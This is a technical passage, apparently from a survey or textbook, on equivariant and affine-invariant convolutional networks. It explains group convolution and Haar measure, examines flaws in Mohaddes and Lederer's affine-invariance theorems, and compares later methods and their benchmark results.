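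*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a thesis, notes that such work leaves open how much data a deep CNN trained by gradient descent needs. The random hierarchy model studies this question with artificial data. Random rules expand each class into a few high-level features, and each of those into lower-level ones, until they produce the input. Different combinations of low-level features can stand for the same high-level feature. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) reports that the number of examples deep networks need grows as a power of the input size, not exponentially. The networks succeed by learning a hierarchical representation that treats interchangeable combinations alike. The correlations between low-level features and labels help determine how much data this takes. The model's data are closer to the part-whole structure of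 objects than Gaussian noise is, but they are still abstract symbols combined by random rules.

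## Building invariance into a network with group convolution

Weight sharing reduces the training data a CNN needs because a filter that has learned a pattern at one position can detect it at all the others. But if the pattern also appears rotated, an ordinary CNN has to learn each orientation separately. Group convolution extends weight sharing from shifts to rotations and other transformations.

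### Groups and their action on images

A group is a set of transformations that contains the identity (which changes nothing), the inverse of each member (which undoes it), and the result of performing any two members in sequence. For example, the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Two 90-degree turns make a 180-degree turn, and a 270-degree turn undoes a 90-degree turn.

Let $f(x)$ be the brightness of an image at pixel $x$. A transformation $g$ acts on the image by moving its pixels:

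$$[L_g f](x) = f(g^{-1}x).$$

The inverse appears because the brightness now at $x$ came from the pixel $g^{-1}x$. For an image with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), an anticlockwise quarter turn gives rows (2, 4) and (1, 3). A second turn gives (4, 3) and (2, 1), and two more restore the original.

*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) combined the quarter turns with all shifts by whole pixels. In the resulting group, p4, the order of the operations matters. If we shift the pixel at the origin one place to the right and then make an anticlockwise quarter turn about the origin, the pixel ends up one place above the origin. If we turn first and then shift, it ends up one place to the right. Adding mirror reflections gives a larger group, p4m, with eight orientations instead of four.

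### One proof for two kinds of convolution

With one channel, an ordinary convolutional layer with filter $\psi$ computes

$$[f\star\psi](x) = \sum_y f(y)\,\psi(y-x).$$

As in the cyclic example earlier, shifting the image by $t$ shifts the output by $t$. To write this as a proof that carries over to other groups, apply the layer to the shifted image and put $z$ for $y-t$:

$$[(L_tf)\star\psi](x) = \sum_y \psi(y-x)\,f(y-t) = \sum_z \psi\big(z-(x-t)\big)\,f(z) = [f\star\psi](x-t).$$

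The same argument fails for rotations, because rotating the image does not rotate the filter. The vertical-edge filter with rows (1, 0, −1) gives 3 on a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right. Rotating the patch by 90 degrees makes the edge horizontal, and the filter then gives 0.

Group convolution replaces the difference $y-x$ by its counterpart in a group, $g^{-1}h$:

$$[f\star\psi](g) = \sum_{h} f(h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h).$$

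Here $f$ and $\psi$ assign a number to each member of the group, and the sum runs over all members. For any transformation $u$ in the group, replace $h$ by $uh$:

$$[(L_uf)\star\psi](g) = \sum_h f(u^{-1}h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h) = \sum_h f(h)\,\psi\big((u^{-1}g)^{-1}h\big) = [f\star\psi](u^{-1}g).$$

The only new step is the substitution. It works because $uh$ runs through every member of the group exactly once when $h$ does, just as $y-t$ runs through every pixel when $y$ does. The proof holds even when the order of two transformations matters, so it also covers p4.

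### Lifting, convolution and pooling

An image assigns numbers to pixels, not to members of p4, so the network needs a first layer that converts one into the other. This lifting layer compares the filter with the image in every pose, meaning every combination of position and orientation:

$$[f\star\psi](g) = \sum_y f(y)\,\psi(g^{-1}y).$$

For p4, this produces four feature maps per filter, one for each orientation. At the centre of the bright-to-dark patch above, the edge filter's four responses are (3, 0, −3, 0). Rotating the patch by a quarter turn changes them to (0, 3, 0, −3), which are the same values shifted one place along the list of orientations.

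Later layers use group convolution, in which each filter has separate weights for the four orientations of each input channel. A filter can therefore respond to a corner, where two perpendicular edges meet, and it will detect that corner in all four orientations. As in an ordinary CNN, a ReLU preserves equivariance, and so does a bias if all four orientation maps of a filter share it.

Pooling turns equivariance into invariance. Taking the maximum over the four orientations at each position gives an ordinary feature map that turns with the image. Taking the maximum over positions as well gives a single number that stays the same under every transformation in the group, because a transformation only rearranges the entries. In the edge example, the maximum is 3 before and after the turn.

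The extra orientations need not add weights, but they do add computation. An ordinary layer with 20 input channels, 20 output channels and 3 by 3 filters has 3,600 weights. A p4 layer with 10 input and 10 output channels also has 3,600, since each of its 10 filters covers 40 input maps. But it produces 40 output maps, so it needs 14,400 multiplications per position instead of 3,600. Cohen and Welling call the overhead negligible, but only compared with an ordinary layer whose filter bank is as large as the full set of rotated filters.

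### Early results on digits, toys and photographs

*Deep Symmetry Networks* (Gens and Domingos, 2014), published two years before Cohen and Welling's paper, used a much larger group, the affine transformations of the plane. These transformations map $x$ to $Ax+b$. Since $A$ has four entries and $b$ has two, the feature maps are six-dimensional, and a grid with only ten steps per dimension would have a million points. Gens and Domingos instead computed each feature map at a small number of control points and interpolated between them. In some experiments, they moved each control point to a nearby transformation where the filter matched better. Their networks are therefore only approximately equivariant.

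They tested a network with one affine layer on rotated MNIST, which has 10,000 training digits turned by random angles. The affine network's error was about half that of a network with one convolutional layer. With small training sets, the convolutional network needed about eight times as many examples to reach the same accuracy. They also used NORB, a collection of stereo photographs of toys taken from many angles and under varied lighting, and tested on toys that were not in the training set. On NORB, the convolutional network needed about four times as much data to match the accuracy the affine network reached with the smallest training set. The affine network had this advantage even though an affine map of the plane can only approximate how a solid object's appearance changes as it turns.

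However, the two kinds of network differed in more than their symmetry, and the other differences may account for part of the gain. On the digits, the affine network did best with 20 by 20 filters and the convolutional one with 5 by 5 filters. On NORB, Gens and Domingos arranged some control points by hand to imitate changes in camera height.

Cohen and Welling's comparison is cleaner. They took a seven-layer CNN for rotated MNIST, replaced each convolution with a p4 convolution, and halved the number of filters to keep the number of weights about the same. They also removed dropout, because the new network did better without it. The test error fell from 5.03% to 2.28%, while the best earlier method had reached 3.98%. The digits were rotated by arbitrary angles, so a network can benefit even if it is exactly equivariant only to quarter turns.

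In another version, they pooled over orientations after every layer. Its error was 3.21%, lower than the ordinary CNN's but higher than that of the network that pooled only at the end. Early pooling discards the relative orientation of parts, which later layers could have used. *Learning Invariant Representations for Equivariant Neural Networks Using Orthogonal Moments* (2022) reported an error of 1.62%. But it describes its training digits as upright, whereas Cohen and Welling describe theirs as rotated, so the figures may not be comparable.

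They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, where most objects are upright. The table gives test error with and without data augmentation by mirror images and small shifts.

| Network | Group | Weights | Error, no augmentation | Error, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN | shifts only | 1.37 million | 9.44% | 8.86% |
| All-CNN | p4 | 1.37 million | 8.84% | 7.67% |
| All-CNN | p4m | 1.22 million | 7.59% | 7.04% |
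| ResNet-44 | shifts only | 2.64 million | 9.45% | 5.61% |
| ResNet-44 | p4m | 2.62 million | 6.46% | 4.94% |

Cohen and Welling conclude that group convolution can help even when the data lack the full symmetry. This may be because edges and textures appear in many orientations even if whole cars do not. But the p4 and p4m networks also have more feature maps and do more computation for the same number of weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of these differences from the effect of symmetry. For ResNet-44, augmentation reduced the advantage of p4m from 3.0 percentage points to 0.7, so the network can get part of the same benefit by learning from mirrored images.

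### Why equivariant linear layers must be convolutions

Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, studied networks whose layers each apply a linear map and then a pointwise nonlinearity. They proved that, under two conditions on the group, such a network is equivariant if and only if every linear map is a generalised convolution. The group must be compact, which roughly means that its transformations form a closed and bounded set. It must also be able to move any unit of a layer to the place of any other, as shifts can with pixels.

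Their proof uses Fourier analysis on groups, but a few lines are enough for a finite group whose members index the units of each layer. Any linear layer has the form

$$[\Phi f](g) = \sum_h \kappa(g,h)\,f(h),$$

with a separate weight $\kappa(g,h)$ for every pair. Transforming the input by $u$ must have the same effect as transforming the output by $u$. For this to hold for every $f$, the weights must satisfy

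$$\kappa(ug,uh) = \kappa(g,h) \quad\text{for all } u.$$

Choosing $u = g^{-1}$ gives $\kappa(g,h) = \kappa(e,g^{-1}h)$, where $e$ is the identity. The weight depends only on $g^{-1}h$, so the layer is a group convolution with the filter $\psi(g^{-1}h)$. For shifts, this is ordinary weight sharing. *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (Cohen, Geiger and Weiler, 2018) extends the result to features that themselves change under the transformation, such as arrows that turn with the image.

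The theorem implies nothing about accuracy on new data. It explains weight sharing but not locality, since convolution with a filter as large as the whole image is just as equivariant as convolution with a small one.

It also assumes that every layer transforms along with the input, not just the final output. A network can be invariant as a whole without this property, as *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) shows with a two-layer example. Another example is

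$$\text{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_1-2x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_2) = x_1+x_2.$$

Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves the output unchanged, but it turns the first hidden unit's input into $2x_1+x_2$, which none of the four units computes. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) proves that an equivariant network's layers are also equivariant if the network is identifiable, which roughly means that its function determines its weights up to known rearrangements. The question is still open for ReLU networks.

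The theorem also does not cover nonlinear layers, such as the self-attention layers of a transformer, where the weights between positions depend on the input. In *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces*, Nyholm, Carlsson and colleagues (2025) derive a more general condition that covers both attention and convolution.

On a continuous group, an equivariant linear layer is not always a convolution with an ordinary filter function. Aronsson (2021), in *Homogeneous vector bundles and G-equivariant convolutional neural networks*, gives the example of the identity map, which returns its input unchanged and is equivariant under any group. No ordinary function can serve as its filter, because the filter would have to be an infinitely narrow spike. This seems to contradict Kondor and Trivedi's theorem for continuous compact groups. Aronsson suspects a small difference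 in assumptions but has not found the exact cause. For finite groups and for shifts by whole pixels, Aronsson proves that every equivariant linear layer is a convolution, so the problem does not affect ordinary CNNs.

### Averaging over a group

To average over a finite group, we add up the values and divide by the number of members. A continuous group needs a way to measure sets of transformations that favours no part of the group. The Haar measure $\mu$ does this. For every set $S$ of transformations and every $u$ in the group,

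$$\mu(uS) = \mu(S).$$

This condition determines the measure up to a constant factor. On a finite group it simply counts members, and on the rotations of the plane it measures angle. The total angle is $2\pi$, so the average of a response $F$ over all rotations is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}F(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Turning the image only changes where the integral starts, so the average stays the same.

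Scalings behave differently. The Haar measure of the scalings from factor $a$ to factor $b$ is

$$\int_a^b \frac{ds}{s} = \ln\frac ba.$$

The range from 1 to 2 has measure 0.69, and so does the range from 10 to 20, which is the first range multiplied by 10. The range from $1/S$ to $S$ has measure $2\ln S$, which grows without limit as $S$ increases, so the total measure is infinite and there is no uniform average over all scalings. A group with a Haar measure has finite total measure exactly when it is compact.

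A network can cover only a limited range of scales. Suppose a layer records a filter's response at the scales ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4. Doubling the size of the image moves each response up one scale, so the response at 4 drops out and a new one appears at ¼. The maximum over the five scales can therefore change. Quarter turns do not have this problem, because four of them return the image to its original orientation.

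Shifts of an infinite plane are not compact either. They cause less trouble because an image covers a limited area, so a small filter responds at only finitely many positions, and the sum or maximum over all positions is still finite. Kondor and Trivedi note that, with small changes, their analysis also covers shifts, because shifts belong to one of a few non-compact families that are easy to handle.

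The affine group contains all the scalings, so its total measure is infinite. Its transformations also do not commute, so a measure that is unchanged by multiplication from the left may change under multiplication from the right. For the maps $x \mapsto ax+b$ on a line, the left-invariant measure is $da\,db/a^2$ and the right-invariant measure is $da\,db/|a|$. The substitution in the equivariance proof needs the left-invariant measure.

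Computing the integral is hard too. *Lie Group Decompositions for Equivariant Neural Networks* (2023) notes that earlier methods relied on the exponential map, a standard way of generating transformations from a list of parameters, and that this map does not reach the whole affine group. It can't produce a reflection, for example. Approximating the integral with a grid of transformations takes a lot of computation, because $m$ values for each of $n$ kinds of transformation give $m^n$ terms. Ten values each of scale, rotation and shear give 1,000 terms.

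*Adaptive aggregation of Monte Carlo augmented decomposed filters* (Zhao, Wichtmann and colleagues, 2023) avoids the grid by sampling transformations at random. Its justification treats the Haar measure as a probability distribution, which is correct only for compact groups, although in practice the paper samples from limited ranges. *Affine Invariance in Continuous-Domain Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mohaddes and Lederer, 2023) applies lifting and group convolution to the full affine group, not just a compact part of it.

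## Theorems on invariance under affine transformations and their limits

Mohaddes and Lederer claim that a three-layer group convolutional network is stable under every affine transformation of the plane, including scalings and shears of any strength. Most of their argument holds, but the last step fails because the affine group has infinite total measure.

### The theorem

Write $g = (A, b)$ for the transformation that maps $x$ to $Ax+b$, and $L_gf$ for the image $f$ after the transformation. The network $\Sigma$ lifts an image to the affine group with a kernel (filter) $k_1$, convolves the result over the group with a kernel $k_2$, and integrates the outcome in a projection layer. Theorem 1 states that if the distance between $f_1$ and $L_gf_2$ is less than $\varepsilon$ for some $g$, then

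$$|\Sigma f_1-\Sigma f_2| < c\,\varepsilon, \qquad c = \|k_1\|_1\,\|k_2\|_1.$$

Here $\|k_1\|_1$ is the integral of $|k_1|$ over the plane, and $\|k_2\|_1$ is the integral of $|k_2|$ over the group under the left-invariant Haar measure $\mu$. If the norms are 2 and 3 and the images differ by at most 0.01 after alignment, the outputs should differ by less than 0.06.

Mohaddes and Lederer allow the distance between images to be either the largest difference in brightness at any point or the integral of the difference over the plane. The theorem can't be useful with the integral, because shrinking an image to a fraction $s$ of its width multiplies its integral by $s^2$, so shrinking can bring any image of finite size arbitrarily close to a completely black one. Under the theorem, the network would then have to give every image the same output as the black one. The largest difference avoids this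 problem because shrinking does not change it.

The bound holds for any kernels with finite norms, trained or untrained. It does not involve labels, so it implies nothing about training or test error. If a network with this property had memorised a wrong label for an image, it would also give that label to transformed copies of the image. The theorem also sets no minimum distance between the outputs for different classes, and a network that always outputs zero satisfies it.

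### The lifting and convolution layers

The lifting layer computes

$$F(A,b) = \int \frac{1}{|\det A|}\,k_1\big(A^{-1}(y-b)\big)\,f(y)\,dy = \int k_1(z)\,f(Az+b)\,dz.$$

Substituting $y = Az+b$ gives the second form. The factor $1/|\det A|$ compensates for the change in area, and is 1 for quarter turns and shifts because they preserve area.

Theorem 2 concerns this layer. If $f_1$ and $L_gf_2$ differ by less than $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the second form of the integral shows that their lifted versions differ by at most $\varepsilon\|k_1\|_1$. Lifting is equivariant, so lifting $L_gf_2$ gives the lifted version of $f_2$ moved along the group by $g$. Theorem 3 applies the same reasoning to the convolution, which turns a difference of at most $\varepsilon'$ between two functions on the group into a difference of at most $\varepsilon'\|k_2\|_1$. Together, the theorems prove that the feature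 maps of $f_1$ and $f_2$ agree to within $c\,\varepsilon$ once the feature map of $f_2$ is moved by $g$. Adding a ReLU would not weaken this result, because a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers.

Mohaddes and Lederer also warn that stability can decrease as the determinant of the matrix approaches zero. They base this on an example in which $k_1$ is a single spike at the origin and the lifted image is $f(b)/|\det A|$. But for a spike with total weight 1, the second form of the integral gives $f(b)$, with no determinant, so the example does not support the warning.

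### Why the final integral fails

Theorem 4 has a different assumption from the theorems before it. It requires the *integrated* difference between the two lifted images to be less than $\varepsilon$, while Theorem 2 limits only the largest difference. On a group of infinite measure, a small largest difference does not imply a small integrated one. Consider only shifts and uniform scalings, with positions in a square of area 1 and scales $s$ from 0.01 to 1. The left-invariant measure is $db\,ds/s^3$, so this part of the group has measure

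$$\int_{0.01}^{1}\frac{ds}{s^3} \approx 5{,}000.$$

A constant difference of 0.001 over this region integrates to 5, and smaller scales would make the total larger still.

The assumption in fact almost never holds. For any fixed matrix $A$, integrating the lifted image over all positions gives

$$\int F(A,b)\,db = \int k_1(z)\left(\int f(Az+b)\,db\right)dz = \left(\int k_1\right)\left(\int f\right).$$

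The result is the same for every matrix, and the matrices have infinite total measure. The same calculation applies to the difference between $f_1$ and $L_gf_2$, so its integral over the group is infinite unless the kernel or the difference itself integrates to zero.

The network's output has the same defect. The convolution layer only multiplies the pooled integral by a constant, so the output is infinite for any ordinary image unless this constant or the integral of $k_1$ is zero. If $k_1$ integrates to zero, as an edge filter does, integrating over positions first gives zero for every image. The output is proportional to the total brightness $\int f$, which quadruples when the width and height of an image double. A finite output can therefore be invariant only if it is zero, so no choice of kernels can make it both finite and useful.

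The constant in Theorem 4 is also wrong for this group. The proof integrates $|k_2(h^{-1}g)|$ over $h$ rather than over $g$, which on the affine group gives $\int |k_2(g)|\,|\det A|\,d\mu(g)$ instead of $\|k_2\|_1$. For a kernel concentrated near transformations that double all lengths, the correct value is about four times $\|k_2\|_1$.

Maximum pooling avoids both problems. After the first two layers, the feature maps differ by at most $c\,\varepsilon$ once aligned, so their largest values over the group also differ by at most $c\,\varepsilon$. The bound in Theorem 1 therefore holds if the network takes the supremum over the group instead of the integral. But nobody can search an infinite group exhaustively, and the supremum may contain little information. If neither kernel has negative values, the supremum depends only on the brightest point of the image, because shrinking the kernels around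 that point always gives the largest response.

Integrating linear responses also loses information in an earlier theorem. *How ConvNets Model Non-linear Transformations* (Pal and Savvides, 2017) proves that a unit is invariant if it averages the responses to a filter under all transformations in a group and then applies a nonlinear function. The proof requires a normalised Haar measure and transformations that preserve inner products between images. These conditions exclude the full affine group but allow cyclic shifts. For cyclic shifts, the average response is the mean filter weight times the sum of the pixels, so the unit depends only on total brightness. The paper states that its result also covers maximum pooling, which does not have this problem.

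### Reducing the group integral to ordinary ones

A direct convolution over the affine group requires a six-dimensional integral for every output. Theorem 5 simplifies this for kernels that are a product of a function of position and a function of the matrix. For each matrix, the integral over position is an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, which computers can evaluate quickly with Fourier transforms. The remaining integral runs over all invertible matrices. To compute it, Mohaddes and Lederer split each matrix into two simpler ones:

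$$A = \begin{pmatrix} s & -t\\ t & s\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ u & v\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} s-tu & -tv\\ t+su & sv\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix with $s$ and $t$ rotates the plane and scales it uniformly. The one with $u$ and $v$ shears and stretches it in the vertical direction. If $H$ is the result of the position integral, including its factor $1/|\det A|$, the full integral becomes

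$$\int\!\!\int\!\!\int\!\!\int H(s,t,u,v)\,\frac{du\,dv}{|v|}\,\frac{ds\,dt}{s^2+t^2}.$$

The weights $1/|v|$ and $1/(s^2+t^2)$ are correct, but the printed theorem has two errors. It gives the second column of $A$ as $-t/v$ and $s/v$, but multiplying the matrices gives $-tv$ and $sv$. It also evaluates the kernel at $AB^{-1}$, where the definition of group convolution requires $B^{-1}A$. Both errors are easy to correct, and neither affects the main idea. The theorem does not make an infinite integral finite, so a practical network has to restrict the range of transformations.

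### Experiments with one matrix at a time

Mohaddes and Lederer tested a network with three group-convolution layers against an ordinary CNN with the same fully connected layers. They rendered the digits 0 to 9 in a standard font, applied one fixed matrix to all of them and placed each copy at a random position. They report these accuracies:

| Matrix, row by row | Group network | Ordinary CNN |
|---|---|---|
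| (1, 2), (2, 1) | 69.5% | 31.5% |
| (1, 0.7), (0.7, 1) | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) | 81.5% | 59.5% |

The result for the matrix (1, 2), (2, 1) comes from training on 40 examples per digit. With another matrix, (2.5, 0.7), (0.6, 1.8), the group network did better at every training-set size tested.

These experiments do not test affine invariance, because the training and test images have the same distortion. Each data set in effect contains ten fixed shapes that vary only in position. A network could learn these shapes and still fail on digits distorted by any other matrix. The ordinary CNN's accuracy of 31.5% also suggests a weak baseline, since shifts are the one kind of variation that convolution is designed to handle. A proper test would train the network on undistorted digits and test it on digits distorted by many different matrices.

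### Sampling the affine group

MacDonald, Ramasinghe and Lucey (2021) ran such a test in *Enabling Equivariance for Arbitrary Lie Groups*. They had already built networks for the affine group and the larger group of homographies, which also includes changes of perspective. Both are Lie groups, meaning their members vary smoothly with a fixed number of parameters. The paper proves that lifting and convolution layers can be equivariant under any Lie group, so it anticipates much of what is sound in Mohaddes and Lederer's theorem.

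Their main practical problem was to sample from the Haar measure. They give each filter a small range of transformations around the identity and describe each transformation in that range by a vector $\xi$. The exponential map turns $\xi$ into a transformation, and the right-invariant Haar integral becomes

$$\int_G f(u)\,d\mu_R(u) = \int f(\exp \xi)\,\det\!\left(\frac{1-e^{-\mathrm{ad}_{-\xi}}}{\mathrm{ad}_{-\xi}}\right)d\xi.$$

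The determinant corrects for the way the exponential map stretches volumes. The linear map $\mathrm{ad}_{-\xi}$ measures how far the transformation is from commuting with others. Because the filters cover only a small range, it does not matter that the exponential map misses part of the group. The method draws vectors $\xi_i$ at random with a density proportional to the determinant, then averages:

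$$[f*\psi](u) \approx \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f\big(u\exp(-\xi_i)\big)\,\tilde\psi(\xi_i),$$

where $\tilde\psi$ is the filter written as a function of $\xi$. For a fixed sample, this average is exactly equivariant, even if it approximates the integral badly, because transforming $f$ changes every term in the same way. The first layer is less accurate, since it replaces an integral over the plane with a sum over pixels. Its measured equivariance error was 5.5% for affine transformations and 6.9% for homographies.

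MacDonald and colleagues avoid pooling over the whole group because they expect lifted feature maps to be unbounded. The exact integral doesn't have this problem, because it can't exceed the largest brightness times $\|k_1\|_1$. But their sum over pixels can grow without limit as the filter shrinks. At a tenth of the filter's original width, the factor $1/|\det A|$ is 100, while the filter's value at the pixel under its centre stays the same.

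They therefore take the maximum over a compact set of transformations around the identity. Theorem 4.5 shows that if the feature map reaches its maximum only in the interior of this set, sufficiently small transformations leave the maximum unchanged. A larger transformation can move the peak out of the set or bring a higher one in. The theorem does not specify how small the transformation must be, and this depends on the image.

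They trained on ordinary MNIST digits and tested on affNIST, which contains digits under small affine transformations, and on homNIST, a similar set they made with homographies.

| Network | affNIST | homNIST | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 66% | – | 35.4 million |
| Network equivariant to rotations and reflections | 57.1% | 82.5% | 7.1 million |
| Original capsule network | 79% | 75.0% | 8.1 million |
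| MacDonald and colleagues | 95.1% | 95.7% | about 0.4 million |
| Best earlier capsule network | 97.7% | – | over 0.58 million |

Capsule networks group units so that they can represent the pose of a part as well as its presence. The best capsule network was more accurate on affNIST than the network covered by the invariance theorem, although it has no comparable guarantee. The network with built-in rotations and reflections did worse than an ordinary CNN, so building in some of the right symmetries is not always enough to improve accuracy.

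Using more samples improves accuracy but requires more computation. With 100 samples per convolution, accuracy on affNIST was 94.1% in a single run. It fell to 88.0% with 25 samples and 30.0% with one. MacDonald and colleagues attribute the decline to noisier training, since the sampled convolutions stay equivariant. A straightforward implementation with $L$ convolutional layers and $N$ samples per layer needs $N^L$ evaluations, or a million for three layers with 100 samples each. The networks in the table have only one group convolution after the lifting layer.

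### Transforming feature maps instead of images

An approach that takes less computation is to keep an ordinary CNN and undo the transformation inside it. Spatial transformer networks, for example, learn to shift, turn or rescale an image to a standard pose, and the paper that introduced them suggested that the same module could work on feature maps at any depth. *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (Jansson, Maydanskiy and colleagues, 2020) proves that transforming feature maps cannot undo general affine transformations of the image, even when the exact transformation is known.

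For a single layer with filter $\lambda$, suppose we transform the image by a matrix $A$, apply the filter and then transform the feature map back. A change of variables shows that the result is the same as applying a different filter to the original image:

$$\lambda_A(x) = |\det A|\,\lambda(Ax).$$

The two feature maps can agree for every image only if $\lambda = \lambda_A$. If $A$ doubles all lengths, $\lambda_A$ is half as wide as $\lambda$, so no non-zero filter of finite size meets this condition. Shears fail too, because repeating one moves almost every point arbitrarily far away, so an invariant filter would have to extend infinitely far. Rotations and reflections can work, but only with filters that have the same symmetry. Such a filter could detect an edge but not its direction, which later layers often need.

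Other spatial transformations of the feature map can't replace the inverse. With any other alignment, matching positions in the two maps depend on entirely different parts of the image once they are far enough from the origin.

The multi-layer proof uses the network's output rather than its individual filters. Let $\mu(f)$ be the output at the origin, which depends only on a bounded receptive field. If transforming the feature map undoes the change in the image, then $\mu(L_Af) = \mu(f)$ for every image $f$. For a scaling, we can set everything outside the receptive field to black without changing $\mu$, then shrink what remains repeatedly. Invariance keeps the output fixed while the image approaches a black one, so a continuous network must give every image the same output as a black image. Jansson and colleagues prove this for any matrix $A$ with an eigenvalue whose absolute value is not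 1.

Jansson and colleagues consider only transformations that move values within a feature map. Their result is therefore compatible with the equivariance of group convolution, in which a rotation also permutes the maps for different orientations. Shifts are an exception to their result because ordinary convolution is already equivariant to them.

### Aligning the input

Transforming the input image back to a standard pose, called canonicalisation, does work, because the network then receives the same image every time. In *Lie Algebra Canonicalization*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2024) add this step to an already trained network. They define an energy that is low for images resembling the training data and search the group for the transformation that minimises it. For digits, the energy comes from a variational autoencoder, a model that estimates how typical an image is.

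With this step, an ordinary CNN's accuracy on affNIST rose from 62.9% to 97.2%. MacDonald and colleagues' affine network reached 94.3% in the same comparison. The CNN's accuracy on undistorted digits fell slightly, from 98.5% to 97.9%. The search is difficult because the energy can have many local minima along the set of transformed images. Shumaylov and colleagues therefore start gradient descent from several points, but the network is exactly invariant only if the search reaches the same best pose each time.

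If the group is not compact, there may also be no best pose. They give the example of points in the plane under scaling, with the squared distance from the origin as the energy. Scaling can move any other point closer to the origin, but never onto it. They solve this by also allowing limits of transformed inputs. But all the points then share the same limit and become indistinguishable, so the energy must not favour endless shrinking.

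In *Affine Steerable Equivariant Layer for Canonicalization of Neural Networks*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead use an affine-equivariant network for canonicalisation. Their layer is steerable, so its features can change with the transformation in a specified way, as an arrow drawn on an image turns with the image. They present it as the first steerable layer for the affine group.

### Other ways to handle the group

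An older method, *Warped Convolutions* (Henriques and Vedaldi, 2017), avoids group integrals by changing coordinates. It resamples an image once so that the chosen transformations become shifts, then applies an ordinary convolution. For rotation and scaling about a fixed centre, the new coordinates are the angle and the logarithm of the distance $r$ from the centre. Doubling the image's scale adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to every $\ln r$, and a quarter turn adds 90 degrees to every angle. The method is as fast as ordinary convolution, but it works only for commutative groups with two parameters, which excludes the full affine group.

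Recent designs cover more of the affine group. *Lie Group Decompositions for Equivariant Neural Networks* splits the matrices with positive determinant into simpler parts and handles integration over each part separately. This parametrizes the whole set without relying on the exponential map to reach every matrix. The method outperformed previous proposals on the standard affine test. *Efficient 3D affinely equivariant CNNs with adaptive fusion of augmented spherical Fourier-Bessel* (2024) proves a similar decomposition for three dimensions. This decomposition covers every matrix with positive determinant, so it excludes mirror reflections.

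Differential invariants make sampling unnecessary. They are combinations of an image's derivatives that keep the same value at corresponding points after a transformation. With subscripts for partial derivatives, one classical example for the affine group is

$$I = \frac{f_x^2f_{yy} - 2f_xf_yf_{xy} + f_y^2f_{xx}}{f_{xx}f_{yy}-f_{xy}^2}.$$

An affine transformation divides both the numerator and the denominator by $(\det A)^2$, so the ratio does not change. The ratio's main practical weakness is that its denominator is zero wherever the image is flat or varies in only one direction, as it does along a straight edge.

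Li, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Affine Equivariant Networks Based on Differential Invariants*, built networks from invariants of this general kind. They report a 3.37% improvement in accuracy on affNIST over MacDonald and colleagues' network, without training on transformed digits. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Projective Equivariant Networks via Second-order Fundamental Differential Invariants*, extended the approach to changes of perspective.

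### Continuous images and pixel images

Mohaddes and Lederer's theorem assumes an image with a brightness at every point of an infinite plane. A camera image has a limited number of pixels, so enlarging it cannot add detail, and shrinking it permanently merges details. It also has borders, so enlarging an object can push part of it out of the frame, and shrinking the image leaves an area around it that the camera never recorded. These changes cannot be undone, so they do not form a group. Resampling also causes aliasing, which can break even the shift equivariance of an ordinary CNN.

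The largest-difference distance makes this problem worse. Suppose two images show the same page of sharp black (0) print on white (1), but one letter is a hundredth of a pixel further to the right in one of them. No affine transformation can line up that letter and all the others at once, so the continuous images always differ by 1 in some narrow strip. The theorem's $\varepsilon$ must then be greater than 1, although the images look identical. Blurring both images would reduce the difference but also remove detail.

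### Distinctions that full invariance removes

Even a perfect affine-invariant network would be unsuitable for many tasks. Stretching a circle horizontally turns it into an ellipse, so the network would have to give both the same output. The invariant $I$, for example, equals $2f$ at every point for both the round pattern $f = x^2+y^2$ and the stretched pattern $f = x^2/4+y^2$. All triangles would also get the same output, because an affine transformation can move the corners of any triangle to those of any other. All parallelograms, including squares, would likewise be indistinguishable from one another.

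*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 6, which looks like a 9 after a 180-degree turn. If the two digits have exactly the same shape and are equally common, a fully invariant classifier gets half of the 6s and 9s wrong, however much data it trains on. The affNIST test does not reveal these errors because its transformations are close to the identity.

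King and colleagues therefore aim for stability under small transformations and sensitivity to large ones. They apply each filter in a set $G$ of poses but take the maximum only over a set $H$ of neighbouring poses. In one example, the network compares a filter with the image at 12 angles, 30 degrees apart, and pools the results in groups of three. This leaves four feature maps, which change places when the image is rotated by a quarter turn. The network can still distinguish a 6 from a 9 because it does not pool over all the angles.

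They also prove how much a small transformation $g = (A,b)$ with positive determinant can change a smooth filter $\psi$. They rescale the brightness of transformed filters so that $\|\psi\|$, the square root of the integral of $\psi^2$, stays the same. The change is then at most

$$\|L_g\psi-\psi\| \le C_A\,\big\||x|\,\nabla\psi\big\| + \tfrac12|\ln\det A|\,\|\psi\| + |b|\,\|\nabla\psi\|.$$

The number $C_A$ measures how far the matrix is from the identity. For a rotation it is the angle in radians, and for a uniform enlargement it is the logarithm of the scale factor. A 10-degree rotation gives $C_A \approx 0.175$ and a determinant of 1, so only the first term remains. A 10% enlargement gives $C_A \approx 0.095$ and also multiplies $\|\psi\|$ by about 0.095.

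The filter's response to an image $f$ can change by at most $\|f\|$ times the size of the change in the filter, and taking a maximum doesn't increase the difference. This bounds the change in each pooled response without an integral over an infinite group. The bound is looser far from the centre of a rotation, because its last term has to include the distance the pattern moves. At 50 pixels from the centre, a 10-degree turn moves a pattern by about 8.7 pixels.

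## Stability under small deformations

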